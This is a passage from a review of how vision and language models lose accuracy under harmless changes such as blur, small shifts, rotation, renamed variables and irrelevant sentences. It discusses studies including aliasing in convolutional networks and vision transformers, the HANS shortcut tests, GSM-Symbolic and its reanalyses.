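| Change | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
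| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Liu and colleagues describe the models as generally not robust. That seems too harsh for noise, which lowered DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point. Even the largest drop in the table is about as large as the drop in older ImageNet models on newly collected photographs. The losses are still serious where clean accuracy is high. For example, frost raised CLIP's error rate on food images from 8 to almost 21 percent. The noise was also mild, with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 compared with up to 0.38 in ImageNet-C, so the small losses do not show that strong noise has become harmless.

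The study also measured how far each change moves a model's features. Both families turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers scaled to have length 1, which a simple classifier can use. For each picture, Liu and colleagues found the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all its altered versions. Its radius is 0 if the changes have no effect and at most 1. Across the nine changes, the average radius correlated with the loss of accuracy at 0.89 to 0.93 for the DINOv2 classifiers and 0.92 to 0.94 for the CLIP ones. This is direct evidence that changes do more harm when they move features further, although the correlations cover only nine kinds of change and the radius ignores direction.

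Size alone does not explain the differences between models. Within the CLIP family, vision transformers, which compare pieces of a picture with one another, had smaller radii than ResNets of similar size. Larger CLIP models generally had larger radii, but the larger DINOv2 model had smaller ones. DINOv2 moved less than a CLIP model of the same architecture and size under JPEG compression (0.038 against 0.084) but more under defocus blur (0.146 against 0.108).

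There is less evidence on vision-language models. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 pictures that two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and SmolVLM2-500M, had both got right, and each model got three wrong. Since both started at 100 percent, their scores could only fall, and three errors are too few to show how the models compare. The larger test by Saxena and colleagues, described earlier, found a substantial loss under mild glass blur, which was also the most damaging change for CLIP on ImageNet. Many vision-language models use image encoders trained in a similar way to CLIP, so they may share this weakness.

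## How rotation and small displacements cause errors

Rotating or shifting a picture moves its pixel values to new positions but keeps nearly all of its content, whereas noise changes the values themselves. Networks fail on rotated or shifted pictures for three main reasons. They skip positions when they shrink a picture internally, their training photographs are mostly upright and centred, and what they learn about rotating one kind of object does not carry over to other kinds.

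### Skipping positions

A convolutional network uses the same detectors everywhere in a picture, so moving a cow three pixels to the right should move the responses of an ear detector by the same amount. If the network then sums the responses across the whole picture, the total should stay the same. Designers of such networks have relied on this argument since the 1980s.

The argument fails because nearly all convolutional networks save computation by subsampling, which means keeping only some of the responses, typically every second one in each direction. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example with max-pooling, a common operation that takes the larger of two neighbouring values and then moves on by two positions.

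| | Original | Shifted by one position |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| After max-pooling | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| After max-pooling with a blur | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |

The shift changes only the signal's position, yet the total after max-pooling doubles from 2 to 4. The last row shows Zhang's remedy, which takes the larger value of every overlapping pair and averages each result with its neighbours before skipping every second position. The total is then 3 both before and after the shift.

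The underlying problem is aliasing, in which detail too fine for the sampling turns into a false coarse pattern. Aliasing also makes wheels in films appear to spin backwards. Under the sampling theorem from signal processing, avoiding aliasing requires at least two samples for each cycle of the finest pattern present.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, proved that subsampling does no harm when this condition holds. Let $r(x)$ be a detector's response at position $x$, and let $x_i$ be the positions that the network keeps. If the kept responses are enough to reconstruct all the others with an interpolating function $B$, then

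$$\sum_x r(x)=\sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i)=K\sum_i r(x_i),$$

where the constant $K$ is the same for every kept position. The total over the kept positions is therefore proportional to the total over all positions, which a shift cannot change.

Real networks do not meet the condition. Azulay and Weiss moved ImageNet pictures by a single pixel and counted how often six widely used networks changed their answer. Three of the networks did so 6 to 7 percent of the time on crops like those used in training, and 18 to 20 percent of the time on pictures that were shrunk and placed on a black background. The highest rate in any test was about 30 percent. Some of these changes must have turned a wrong answer into a right one, so the figures measure instability rather than lost accuracy. But Azulay and Weiss had not searched for harmful shifts, and a person could not see the difference between the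 two pictures.

Two further experiments link the instability to subsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the responses of a network's layers. For early layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5 percent of the answers, and the rate rose with depth as the subsampling steps accumulated. They also used CIFAR-10 to train a network that had no subsampling. It was highly accurate, and shifts did not change its answers, even for pictures of a size not used in training. Such a network needs too much computation to be practical for large pictures.

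### Why a blur is only a partial repair

Zhang's blur works well on small pictures. A CIFAR-10 network trained without shifted copies gave the same answer to two shifted versions of a picture 88.1 percent of the time, and the widest blur raised this to 98.1 percent. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the blur raised this agreement by at most 2.1 percentage points. It also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is surprising because a blur removes information.

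Azulay and Weiss found that networks with the blur still changed their answer for about 15 percent of shrunken pictures after a one-pixel shift. They explained this with a second one-dimensional example, in which a single spike passes through a wide blur, subsampling and a ReLU unit that first subtracts 5.

| Step | Original | Total | Shifted by one position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
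| After the blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| Less 5, negatives set to 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |

Azulay and Weiss list the surviving value as 6, without subtracting the 5, but the conclusion is the same. The blur keeps the totals equal up to the third row, and then the ReLU unit makes them differ. Blurring solves the problem for a linear system, but a nonlinear unit can create new fine detail after the blur. Whether it does depends on the weights the network has learned.

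*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes another fix, which uses the picture's content to choose which positions to keep. It gives perfect invariance without any blur, at least for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. A moving camera brings new content into view, so the shifts it produces are not circular.

### Transformers still have the fault

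Vision transformers subsample even more abruptly. A standard one cuts the picture into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a single list of numbers. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this is the same as a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time. Shifting the picture by one pixel changes the content of every square.

They rebuilt a transformer called XCiT so that each layer avoids aliasing, and compared the result with the ordinary version and one that uses the content-based sampling just described. The table gives percentages for ImageNet pictures under circular shifts. In the worst-shift column, a picture counts as correct only if the model gets it right at all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction.

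| Version | Accuracy | Same answer after a whole-pixel shift | Same answer after a half-pixel shift | Accuracy at the worst shift | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 69 |
| Content-based sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 487 |

The ordinary version loses 11 points at the worst shift, while the alias-free version loses half a point. Both learned from the same photographs, so the architecture accounts for nearly all of the ordinary version's loss. The alias-free version also did best on shifts that imitate a moving camera, but it takes seven times as long to train.

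Training on large collections of pictures has not removed the fault either. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested models that included DINOv2 and an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned pictures. A one-pixel shift significantly changed the models' internal representation of about 40 percent of the test pictures. This is not an error rate, because a changed representation does not always produce a wrong answer. Models built to withstand circular shifts still failed on realistic one-pixel shifts 11 percent of the time. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) addresses the problem without changing the trained model, by averaging its predictions over several placements of the grid that divides each picture into squares.

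Sampling matters for rotation too, because a slight rotation shifts each small part of the picture. Rotating a 224 × 224 pixel picture by one degree moves the middle of each edge by about two pixels. Rotation also changes the direction of every line and stripe. Convolution applies the same detector at every position but not at every angle, so even a network with perfect sampling can respond differently to a rotated picture.

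### Upright, centred photographs

Standard training shows a network randomly placed crops of each picture. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches it to cope with shifts only in pictures like those in its training set, which photographers have framed in very regular ways. Nearly all ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre.

Researchers measured how closely each test picture resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, as judged by a network's internal features. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical pictures, those that closely resembled their neighbours. For the least typical, it changed the answer nearly 30 percent of the time, even though the researchers cropped every picture the way the training pictures had been cropped. The same sampling fault affects both groups, so its effect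 depends heavily on the training data. Typical pictures probably have larger margins, which would keep the shift from changing the answer.

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known measurements of small rotations. The researchers rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10 percent of their width. In the random tests, they applied one randomly chosen change to each picture. In the worst-case tests, they tried up to 775 combinations of angle and shift on each picture, and counted it as correct only if the network classified it correctly every time. The table gives percent accuracy for ordinary networks. MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits.

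| Pictures | Unchanged | Random shift | Worst shift | Random rotation | Worst rotation | Random, both | Worst, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 98.6 | 89.8 | 95.7 | 71.0 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 88.5 | 66.2 | 75.4 | 24.7 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 73.2 | 60.4 | 67.9 | 45.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |

The most alarming figures in the table come from searching for the worst case. A random rotation lowered ImageNet accuracy by 8 points, less than the 11 to 14 points that ImageNet models typically lost on newly collected photographs. The random changes did much more harm on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide.

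Rotation did more harm than shifting on all three datasets. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, one likely reason is that the random crops used in ordinary training shift the object but don't rotate it. When Engstrom and colleagues trained an ImageNet network without random crops, its accuracy at the worst shift was 45.2 percent, compared with 60.4 percent with them.

Training networks on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised their accuracy on such pictures from 60.9 to 90.9 percent on CIFAR-10, so most of the average loss there came from a lack of these pictures in training. On ImageNet, the same training raised this accuracy only from 63.4 to 68.6 percent. Worst-case accuracy barely changed, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 10 percentage points.

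The angles at which a network misclassifies a given picture are often scattered. It may be right at one angle, wrong at a slightly larger one and right again beyond that. A simple bias towards upright pictures would not explain these gaps, because it would make errors more likely as the tilt grows. Aliasing may contribute, because each small turn places the picture differently on the pixel grid.

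Part of the measured loss in accuracy comes from how the test pictures are made. Rotating a square picture leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. Networks trained with black corners did markedly worse when the corners were filled with a mirror image of the picture, and vice versa. Lost content is not the main cause, because random rotations and shifts still lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.6 to 46.6 percent when a black border kept the whole picture in view.

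### Objects in unusual poses

Abbas and Deny (2023) studied larger rotations, including ones that show an object from below or behind, in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*. They placed detailed 3D models of 17 objects on photographic or plain grey backgrounds and turned each object about one of three axes. The resulting 27,540 pictures show the objects at least 11 degrees from upright.

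All 38 networks tested were less accurate on pictures of rotated objects than on pictures of upright ones. The loss ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and averaged 29.5. The best network was trained on 300 million pictures, including rotated copies, and networks trained on very large collections generally lost less accuracy. Accuracy was lowest when the object was turned by 90 degrees out of the picture plane.

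Rotating an object within the picture plane, like tilting a photograph, was only slightly less harmful for most networks than turning the object to reveal another side. Rotation within the plane shows the same side of the object, which suggests that unfamiliar surfaces are not the main difficulty.

An upright background can help or hinder a network in recognising a rotated object. Abbas and Deny compared pictures in which only the object was turned with pictures in which the background turned with it. The weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, and they lost accuracy when only the background was rotated. Abbas and Deny conclude that these networks take useful cues from an upright background. The best networks did better when the background turned with the object, or when there was no natural background, than when the background stayed upright. For these networks, the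 problem seems to be the mismatch between a turned object and an upright scene.

Changes in pose and size also compound each other. If a network is right 80 percent of the time on rotated objects and 80 percent of the time on objects of unusual size, multiplying the two rates predicts 64 percent when both change. This rule fitted most of the networks well. When objects were rotated about all three axes and also changed in size, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points.

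The problem is probably smaller in ordinary use than these losses suggest. Abbas and Deny selected objects that a ResNet-50 already recognised more than 90 percent of the time when upright, so the networks started from a high accuracy. They had no human scores for comparison, and they acknowledge that some views, such as a jeep seen from below, may not show enough to identify the object.

They also tested the networks on about 10,000 pictures taken from videos that people had made while walking around real objects. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on the re-collected ImageNet photographs, where it was already 10.4 points lower than on the original ImageNet pictures. The people making the videos rarely turned the objects over, so this test contains fewer extreme poses. The results suggest that everyday changes of viewpoint can reduce accuracy less than switching to a new collection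 of ordinary photographs.

### From one kind of object to another

A child who has seen toys from every angle but wardrobes only upright would still recognise a wardrobe lying on its side. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether networks can make the same inference. They rotated copies of every handwritten digit in MNIST to evenly spaced angles around the full circle. The training set included nine of the digits at all these angles but left out the upright copies of the tenth, such as 5. A network that had learned rotation in general from the other nine should recognise an upright 5.

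Perin and Deny trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on pictures rotated to eight angles, 45 degrees apart. All three did about as well on new pictures of the familiar kinds as on the training pictures, but much worse on the upright 5s. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, even though some networks suddenly learn a general rule long after they have fitted their training examples.

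Accuracy on the missing pose improved gradually as the researchers added more angles, and all three networks succeeded once the angles were close enough together. At that spacing, an upright 5 looks nearly the same as a 5 tilted by a few degrees, so the networks can classify it by its resemblance to pictures they have seen, without having learned anything about rotation in general.

### The kernel formula

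Perin and Deny explain the result with a theory of infinitely wide networks, which have infinitely many units in each layer. Under certain conditions, such a network makes the same predictions as kernel regression, which predicts a picture's label from the picture's similarity to the training examples. The kernel is the function that measures this similarity, and the network's architecture fixes it before training begins.

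The simplest case has two digits, each at $N$ evenly spaced angles, with the label +1 for one digit and −1 for the other. The $2N$ pictures form a circle in which the two digits alternate, and the theory assumes that the similarity of any two pictures depends only on how many places apart they are. If one picture is missing from the training set, the error in its predicted label is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle}.$$

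The terms have the following meanings:

- The $\lambda$s are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all $2N$ pictures. Each belongs to one wave pattern around the circle, and its size is the strength that the kernel gives to that pattern.
- $\lambda_N$ belongs to the fastest pattern, which alternates between +1 and −1 just as the labels do. It equals a picture's total similarity to its own digit at all angles, minus its total similarity to the other digit at all angles.
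- $\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle$ is the average of $1/\lambda$ over all the patterns. It becomes large when neighbouring angles look nearly alike, because some patterns then have almost no strength.

The prediction is $1-\varepsilon$ times the right label, so it has the correct sign whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

The formula follows from a standard result that the error on a missing picture $i$ is $(K^{-1}y)_i/(K^{-1})_{ii}$, where $K$ is the table of similarities and $y$ is the list of labels. Since the labels follow the fastest pattern, $K^{-1}y=y/\lambda_N$. Every diagonal entry of $K^{-1}$ equals the average of $1/\lambda$.

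Two digits, each shown upright and upside down, are enough to show how this works. Let every picture have similarity 1 to itself, $a$ to the other pose of the same digit and $b$ to both poses of the other digit. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are $1+a+2b$, $1-a$ (twice) and $\lambda_N=1+a-2b$.

| Similarity to own other pose, $a$ | Similarity to other digit, $b$ | Error, $\varepsilon$ | Prediction (right answer 1) |
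|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

In the first row, the missing picture looks more like the other digit than like its own digit upside down, so the prediction is wrong. In the last row, the two poses of each digit look almost the same and the prediction is nearly perfect. In every row, the network sees the other digit in both poses during training, but it learns nothing about rotation from it, because the other digit enters the formula only through its similarity to the missing picture.

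In research on networks' preference for simple features, "simple" usually means that similar inputs get similar outputs. This preference can lead to the wrong answer on a rotated image, since an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. Perin and Deny note that such errors may seem to conflict with the preference because rotation is a simple rule, but that is a different sense of "simple".

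### When infinite width matters

Real digits do not form a perfectly regular circle, so Perin and Deny averaged the measured similarities to make the formula apply. The formula's results closely matched the exact predictions for infinitely wide, fully connected networks, and roughly matched those of ordinary trained networks. In a test with all ten digits and 13 examples of each, the predicted and actual accuracies both rose gradually with the number of angles.

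The researchers observed the failure on the missing pose in ordinary networks, so it does not depend on the theory. The assumption of infinite width matters when extending the explanation to other networks. An infinitely wide network of this kind keeps the same measure of similarity throughout training, whereas a real network can learn new features that change which pictures count as similar. If training made upright and upside-down versions of a digit similar, the same formula would predict success. Perin and Deny accept that other starting weights, other datasets or deeper networks might allow this. Their claim that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries is therefore well supported for rotated digits but less certain for large models trained on varied photographs.

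### Building the symmetry in

A network can also have an invariance built into its architecture. Perin and Deny show that a convolutional network that averages its responses over all positions, with no subsampling and with circular edges, gives exactly the same output for every shift of a picture. Some eigenvalues are then zero, $\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle$ becomes infinite and the error vanishes. A convolutional network whose last layer instead gives each position its own weights has no such guarantee.

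Neither design guarantees success on rotated pictures. In tests on pairs of rotated digits, the averaging network still made remarkably small errors, and the formula fitted it less well than the other networks. Perin and Deny suspect that the averaging network uses local patterns that different rotations of a digit share.

Researchers have designed rotation-equivariant networks, whose internal responses change in a predictable way when the picture turns. One way is to apply each detector at several angles as well as at every position. A final step can then combine the results from all the angles to make the answer independent of rotation. The designer has to know the symmetry in advance, and rotations other than quarter-turns do not fit the square pixel grid exactly. The method is also much harder to apply when an object turns in three dimensions, because the new view shows surfaces that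 were hidden before.

Full invariance discards useful information when position or orientation helps identify an object, as orientation does in telling a 6 from a 9. Azulay and Weiss warn that forcing a network to ignore position could lower its accuracy on photographs whose subjects are where photographers usually place them.

### Shortcuts or missing examples?

Sampling errors can occur even when the network has learned no shortcut and the training data has no gap. Aliasing changes features that should stay constant. This does harm only if the network gives those features weight, because a feature's effect on the output is its weight multiplied by how much it changes. Training influences that weight, which may be why predictions are much more stable on typical pictures.

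The upright-photograph bias is mostly a lack of coverage. If cows and camels both appear upright in nearly every training picture, the network cannot use uprightness as a shortcut to tell them apart, but it has few examples that determine its answer for a tilted animal. The bias does create shortcuts when orientation or position differs between classes, or when an upright background helps to identify the object, as it seems to for the weaker networks that Abbas and Deny tested.

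Perin and Deny's task is also mainly about coverage, but its design allows a shortcut. No upright picture in the training set is a 5, so a network that detected uprightness could learn to treat it as evidence against a 5. The kernel theory explains the failure without a separate uprightness detector. Adding more angles would also weaken the shortcut, because an upright digit would be hard to tell from a slightly tilted one. Leaving out the upright pose for several digits would make uprightness a weaker clue and could help separate the two explanations.

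### Recognising an object and naming its rotation

The viewing-time figures in the first section come from a comparison by Ollikka and colleagues of how well people and models recognise objects in unusual poses. According to Perin and Deny's summary, people beat the best deep networks and most vision-language models, which implies that at least one vision-language model kept up. The comparison covers models available by 2024 or 2025.

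Recognising a rotated object is a different ability from identifying how far a picture has been turned. A perfectly rotation-invariant network could recognise objects at any angle but could not identify the angle, because its output would always be the same. A low score on identifying rotations is therefore not evidence that a model fails to recognise rotated objects.

Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models photographs at four orientations in *RotBench* and asked them to identify the orientation of each. Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. The table shows percent accuracy on a set of 50 photographs, with angles measured anticlockwise.

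| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |

The three models averaged 45 to 50 percent on the two sideways orientations. A model that could tell when a picture was on its side, but had to guess which way it had turned, would average 50 percent. Niu and colleagues observed directly that GPT-4o often mistook one sideways orientation for the other. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to name rotations. It became much better at identifying upside-down pictures, but its scores on the two sideways orientations kept fluctuating, with one rising as the other fell. Newer models have since replaced the three in the table, so these scores describe only the 2025 generation.

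*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine small open models could read rotated text and whether they could predict how text would read after rotation. It used short strings that become other readable strings when turned upside down, as 61 becomes 19. Six of the models read more than 90 percent of the strings correctly in both the original and the rotated pictures. But when the models saw only the original and had to predict how it would read after a half-turn, none got more than about 6 percent right.

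The researchers chose strings that look like normal text either way up, so the high reading scores do not show that these models can read ordinary upside-down text. Predicting the rotated string remained far harder than reading it even when the researchers gave models the strings as typed text with no picture, so the failure to predict also has a cause outside vision.

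## Harmless changes to text and language models

Language models also make mistakes after edits that would not confuse a person. The cause is harder to establish than with pictures, because an extra sentence can change what a reader thinks a mathematics problem means, whereas a tilted picture of a cow still clearly shows a cow.

### Noise and rotation in text

Five kinds of edit are the closest counterparts of noise and rotation:

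- **Typing errors.** *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) covers inserted, missing, swapped and substituted letters.
- **Changed formatting**, such as extra spaces, different capitals or a dash in place of a colon.
- **Renamed people or variables.** *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, describes a model that failed a coding task when the function's name changed between "remove_lowercase" and "removeLowercase".
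- **Reordered options** in a multiple-choice question.
- **An added irrelevant sentence.**

Typing errors and formatting changes resemble noise because they disturb the surface of the text. Renaming and reordering are more like rotation, since they keep the content but change how or where it appears. Even a small edit can greatly change a language model's input, because the model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. One wrong letter can replace a familiar token with several unrelated ones. Similarly, a one-pixel shift can change the content of every square in a vision transformer's input.

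An example in the survey also shows how hard it is to write a harmless sentence. The problem asks for Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The answer is 24. An irrelevant sentence adds that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. This implies that he was 14 when Claire was born, so a careful reader might suspect a mistake in the problem.

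### A shortcut identified in advance

The clearest early case comes from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. They suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

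In MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, the rule was right for 2,158 of the pairs it applied to and wrong for 261, an accuracy of 89 percent. About half of the exceptions had a negation such as "not" in the premise only, so a model could handle them with a second crude rule and keep the first.

They then generated 30,000 test pairs from templates. The overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gave the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models trained on MNLI were nearly perfect on the first half but mostly scored below 10 percent on the second, where random guessing would score 50 percent. One of the four was BERT, then a leading language model, which scored 84 percent on ordinary MNLI pairs. When the two sentences differed only in that subject and object were swapped, BERT always answered that the first implied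 the second, as with "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

People did not show this one-sided pattern. Paid online workers averaged 75 percent accuracy on pairs where the premise implied the hypothesis and 77 percent on pairs where it did not. Three linguists averaged 97 percent overall.

Swapping the doctor and the lawyer changes the right answer but not the shortcut, so it isn't a harmless change. But it exposes the same reliance on the shortcut as a harmless change that alters the shortcut and keeps the answer the same.

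McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models after adding 30,000 new pairs built from the same templates, about 8 percent of the original number of training pairs. All the models then did very well on the test, except that one with no access to word order still failed where order was essential. BERT's accuracy on MNLI did not fall. The improvement on the test is strong evidence that the lack of exceptions in training had caused the failure. However, the models may have partly learned the templates. When the researchers left some kinds of pair out of the additions, BERT handled some of those kinds well but scored zero on another.

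In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built a shortcut into the data they used to fine-tune three newer models, versions of OLMo-2 with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The data consisted of facts from Wikipedia, and each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence structure. The models completed 92 to 94 percent of the facts correctly with the structure from training, but only 40 to 51 percent with a structure from another type of fact. When the researchers kept the structure and replaced key words with their opposites, the models still gave the original answer at least 90 percent of the time.

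The models had clearly learned to use sentence structure, but the vague wording of the sentences may have caused some of the drop. To avoid giving clues, Shaib and colleagues wrote every sentence to say only that one thing is related to another, so the structure may have been the main indication of which fact to supply. A person told only that a novelist "has a relationship with" something could reasonably name a country, a language or a prize.

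### Mathematics problems with new names and numbers

In most studies of recent models, the researchers do not know whether the model uses a shortcut, or what it is. The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems, and created 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models tested were generally less accurate on the new versions, though the drop was negligible for some, including GPT-4o. Changing the names reduced accuracy less than changing the numbers.

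Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models match problems to similar ones from training and do not reason formally. They inferred this from the drop in accuracy and did not test it by changing the training data or isolating a cue. They also suggested that some of the original problems may have leaked into the training data. A model that has memorised an answer will do worse when the numbers change, even if it has no faulty general rule for solving problems.

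Random variation explains some of the other results. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the new problems into 50 sets of 100 and considered it notable that one model's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. But if a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores typically differ by about 18. Chance produces a smaller gap if some problems are nearly always easy and others nearly always hard, but a gap of 12 points is not evidence of fragility by itself. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) uses the study to illustrate why such evaluations need statistical tests.

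Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison on 20 of the original open models, allowing for differences in difficulty between problems. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. Contrary to the original claim, the new problems also contained larger numbers than the old ones, and four of the eight changes were no longer significant once the analysis allowed for this. With only 100 original problems, the comparison could easily miss a real drop of a few points, so the other 12 models may also have been affected.

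The remaining drops had more than one cause. One model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the new problems when it wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that it had trouble with calculation. But *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that writing programs was less robust to new names and numbers than reasoning in words, probably because a computer will still run a program that misstates the problem. Długosz and colleagues concluded by elimination that two other models were reproducing patterns from training, but they did not identify the patterns.

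A cleaner test changes only details that cannot affect difficulty. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) does this with 677 pairs of problems that differ only in people's names or in how a number is written, such as "60%" and "60 percent". The researchers discarded any pair in which the edit caused ambiguity. Their main measure counts problems that a model solves before the edit but not after. This can exaggerate the harm. If 4 percent of answers become wrong and another 4 percent become right, the measure is 4 percent even though accuracy has not changed.

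### Irrelevant sentences

Mirzadeh and colleagues found the largest drops in accuracy when they added remarks that seem relevant but are not. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. Two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. One of them was o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Across the whole set, accuracy fell by up to 65 percent. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem, without the remark, generally did not help.

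Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that similar remarks in the training data had usually required subtraction. A model could plausibly learn this as a shortcut, but they did not test the explanation by changing the training data.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a blog post about a rerun in March 2026, offers a different explanation, that many of the added remarks are ambiguous. The original problems with irrelevant remarks were never published, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones. Without filtering, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 judge the remarks, and it rated only 117 of 945 as truly irrelevant. One rejected remark was that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could well change the total. On the 117 remaining problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between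 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o is the most informative of the three models because the 2024 study also tested it and found that its accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.0 percent. Progress in newer models can't explain why GPT-4o lost little accuracy on the filtered problems, so the choice of remarks must matter a great deal.

However, the filter relied on a language model to identify irrelevant remarks, so it may have rejected the very ones that tend to mislead such models. Most people, for example, would probably still count a small kiwi as a kiwi. Human judgements of the same remarks would help to separate ambiguous questions from real failures.

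Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that would mislead reasoning models when added to any problem. They had one model repeatedly edit problems to make another, DeepSeek V3, get them wrong, which worked for 574 of 1,618 problems. DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, also got 114 of the edited problems wrong. The researchers checked the successful edits by hand and found that only 60 percent had kept the original meaning.

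From these they chose three general additions: advice to save money, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting that the answer might be around 175. They tried them on 225 other problems. R1's error rate was 1.5 percent without any addition, but it got 4.5 percent of the problems wrong with at least one of the three.

This tripling is weak evidence, because a model given three attempts is more likely to fail at least once even if the problem is unaltered. If a single attempt fails 1.5 percent of the time and attempts fail independently, at least one of three will fail 4.4 percent of the time. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the same calculation gives 8.2 percent, and the measured figure was 8.0. Real errors tend to cluster on hard problems, which would lower the calculated rates, so the changes may still have some effect.

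The separate results are a fairer comparison, with the three additions multiplying R1's errors by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If these figures follow the order in which Rajeev and colleagues list the sentences, the remark about cats had no effect, although they state in their summary that it more than doubles the chance of an error. The most harmful addition was the suggested answer, which is a hint and so not really irrelevant. The study also does not show whether any shortcut learned in training was involved.

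### What has shrunk and what remains

The strongest reasoning models now cope with edits far more severe than a new name. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from a hard American mathematics competition in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of every word or mixing two problems together word by word. They explained the scrambling rule to the models where needed. A person could recover the text with pen and paper, but few would call such changes harmless.

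| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
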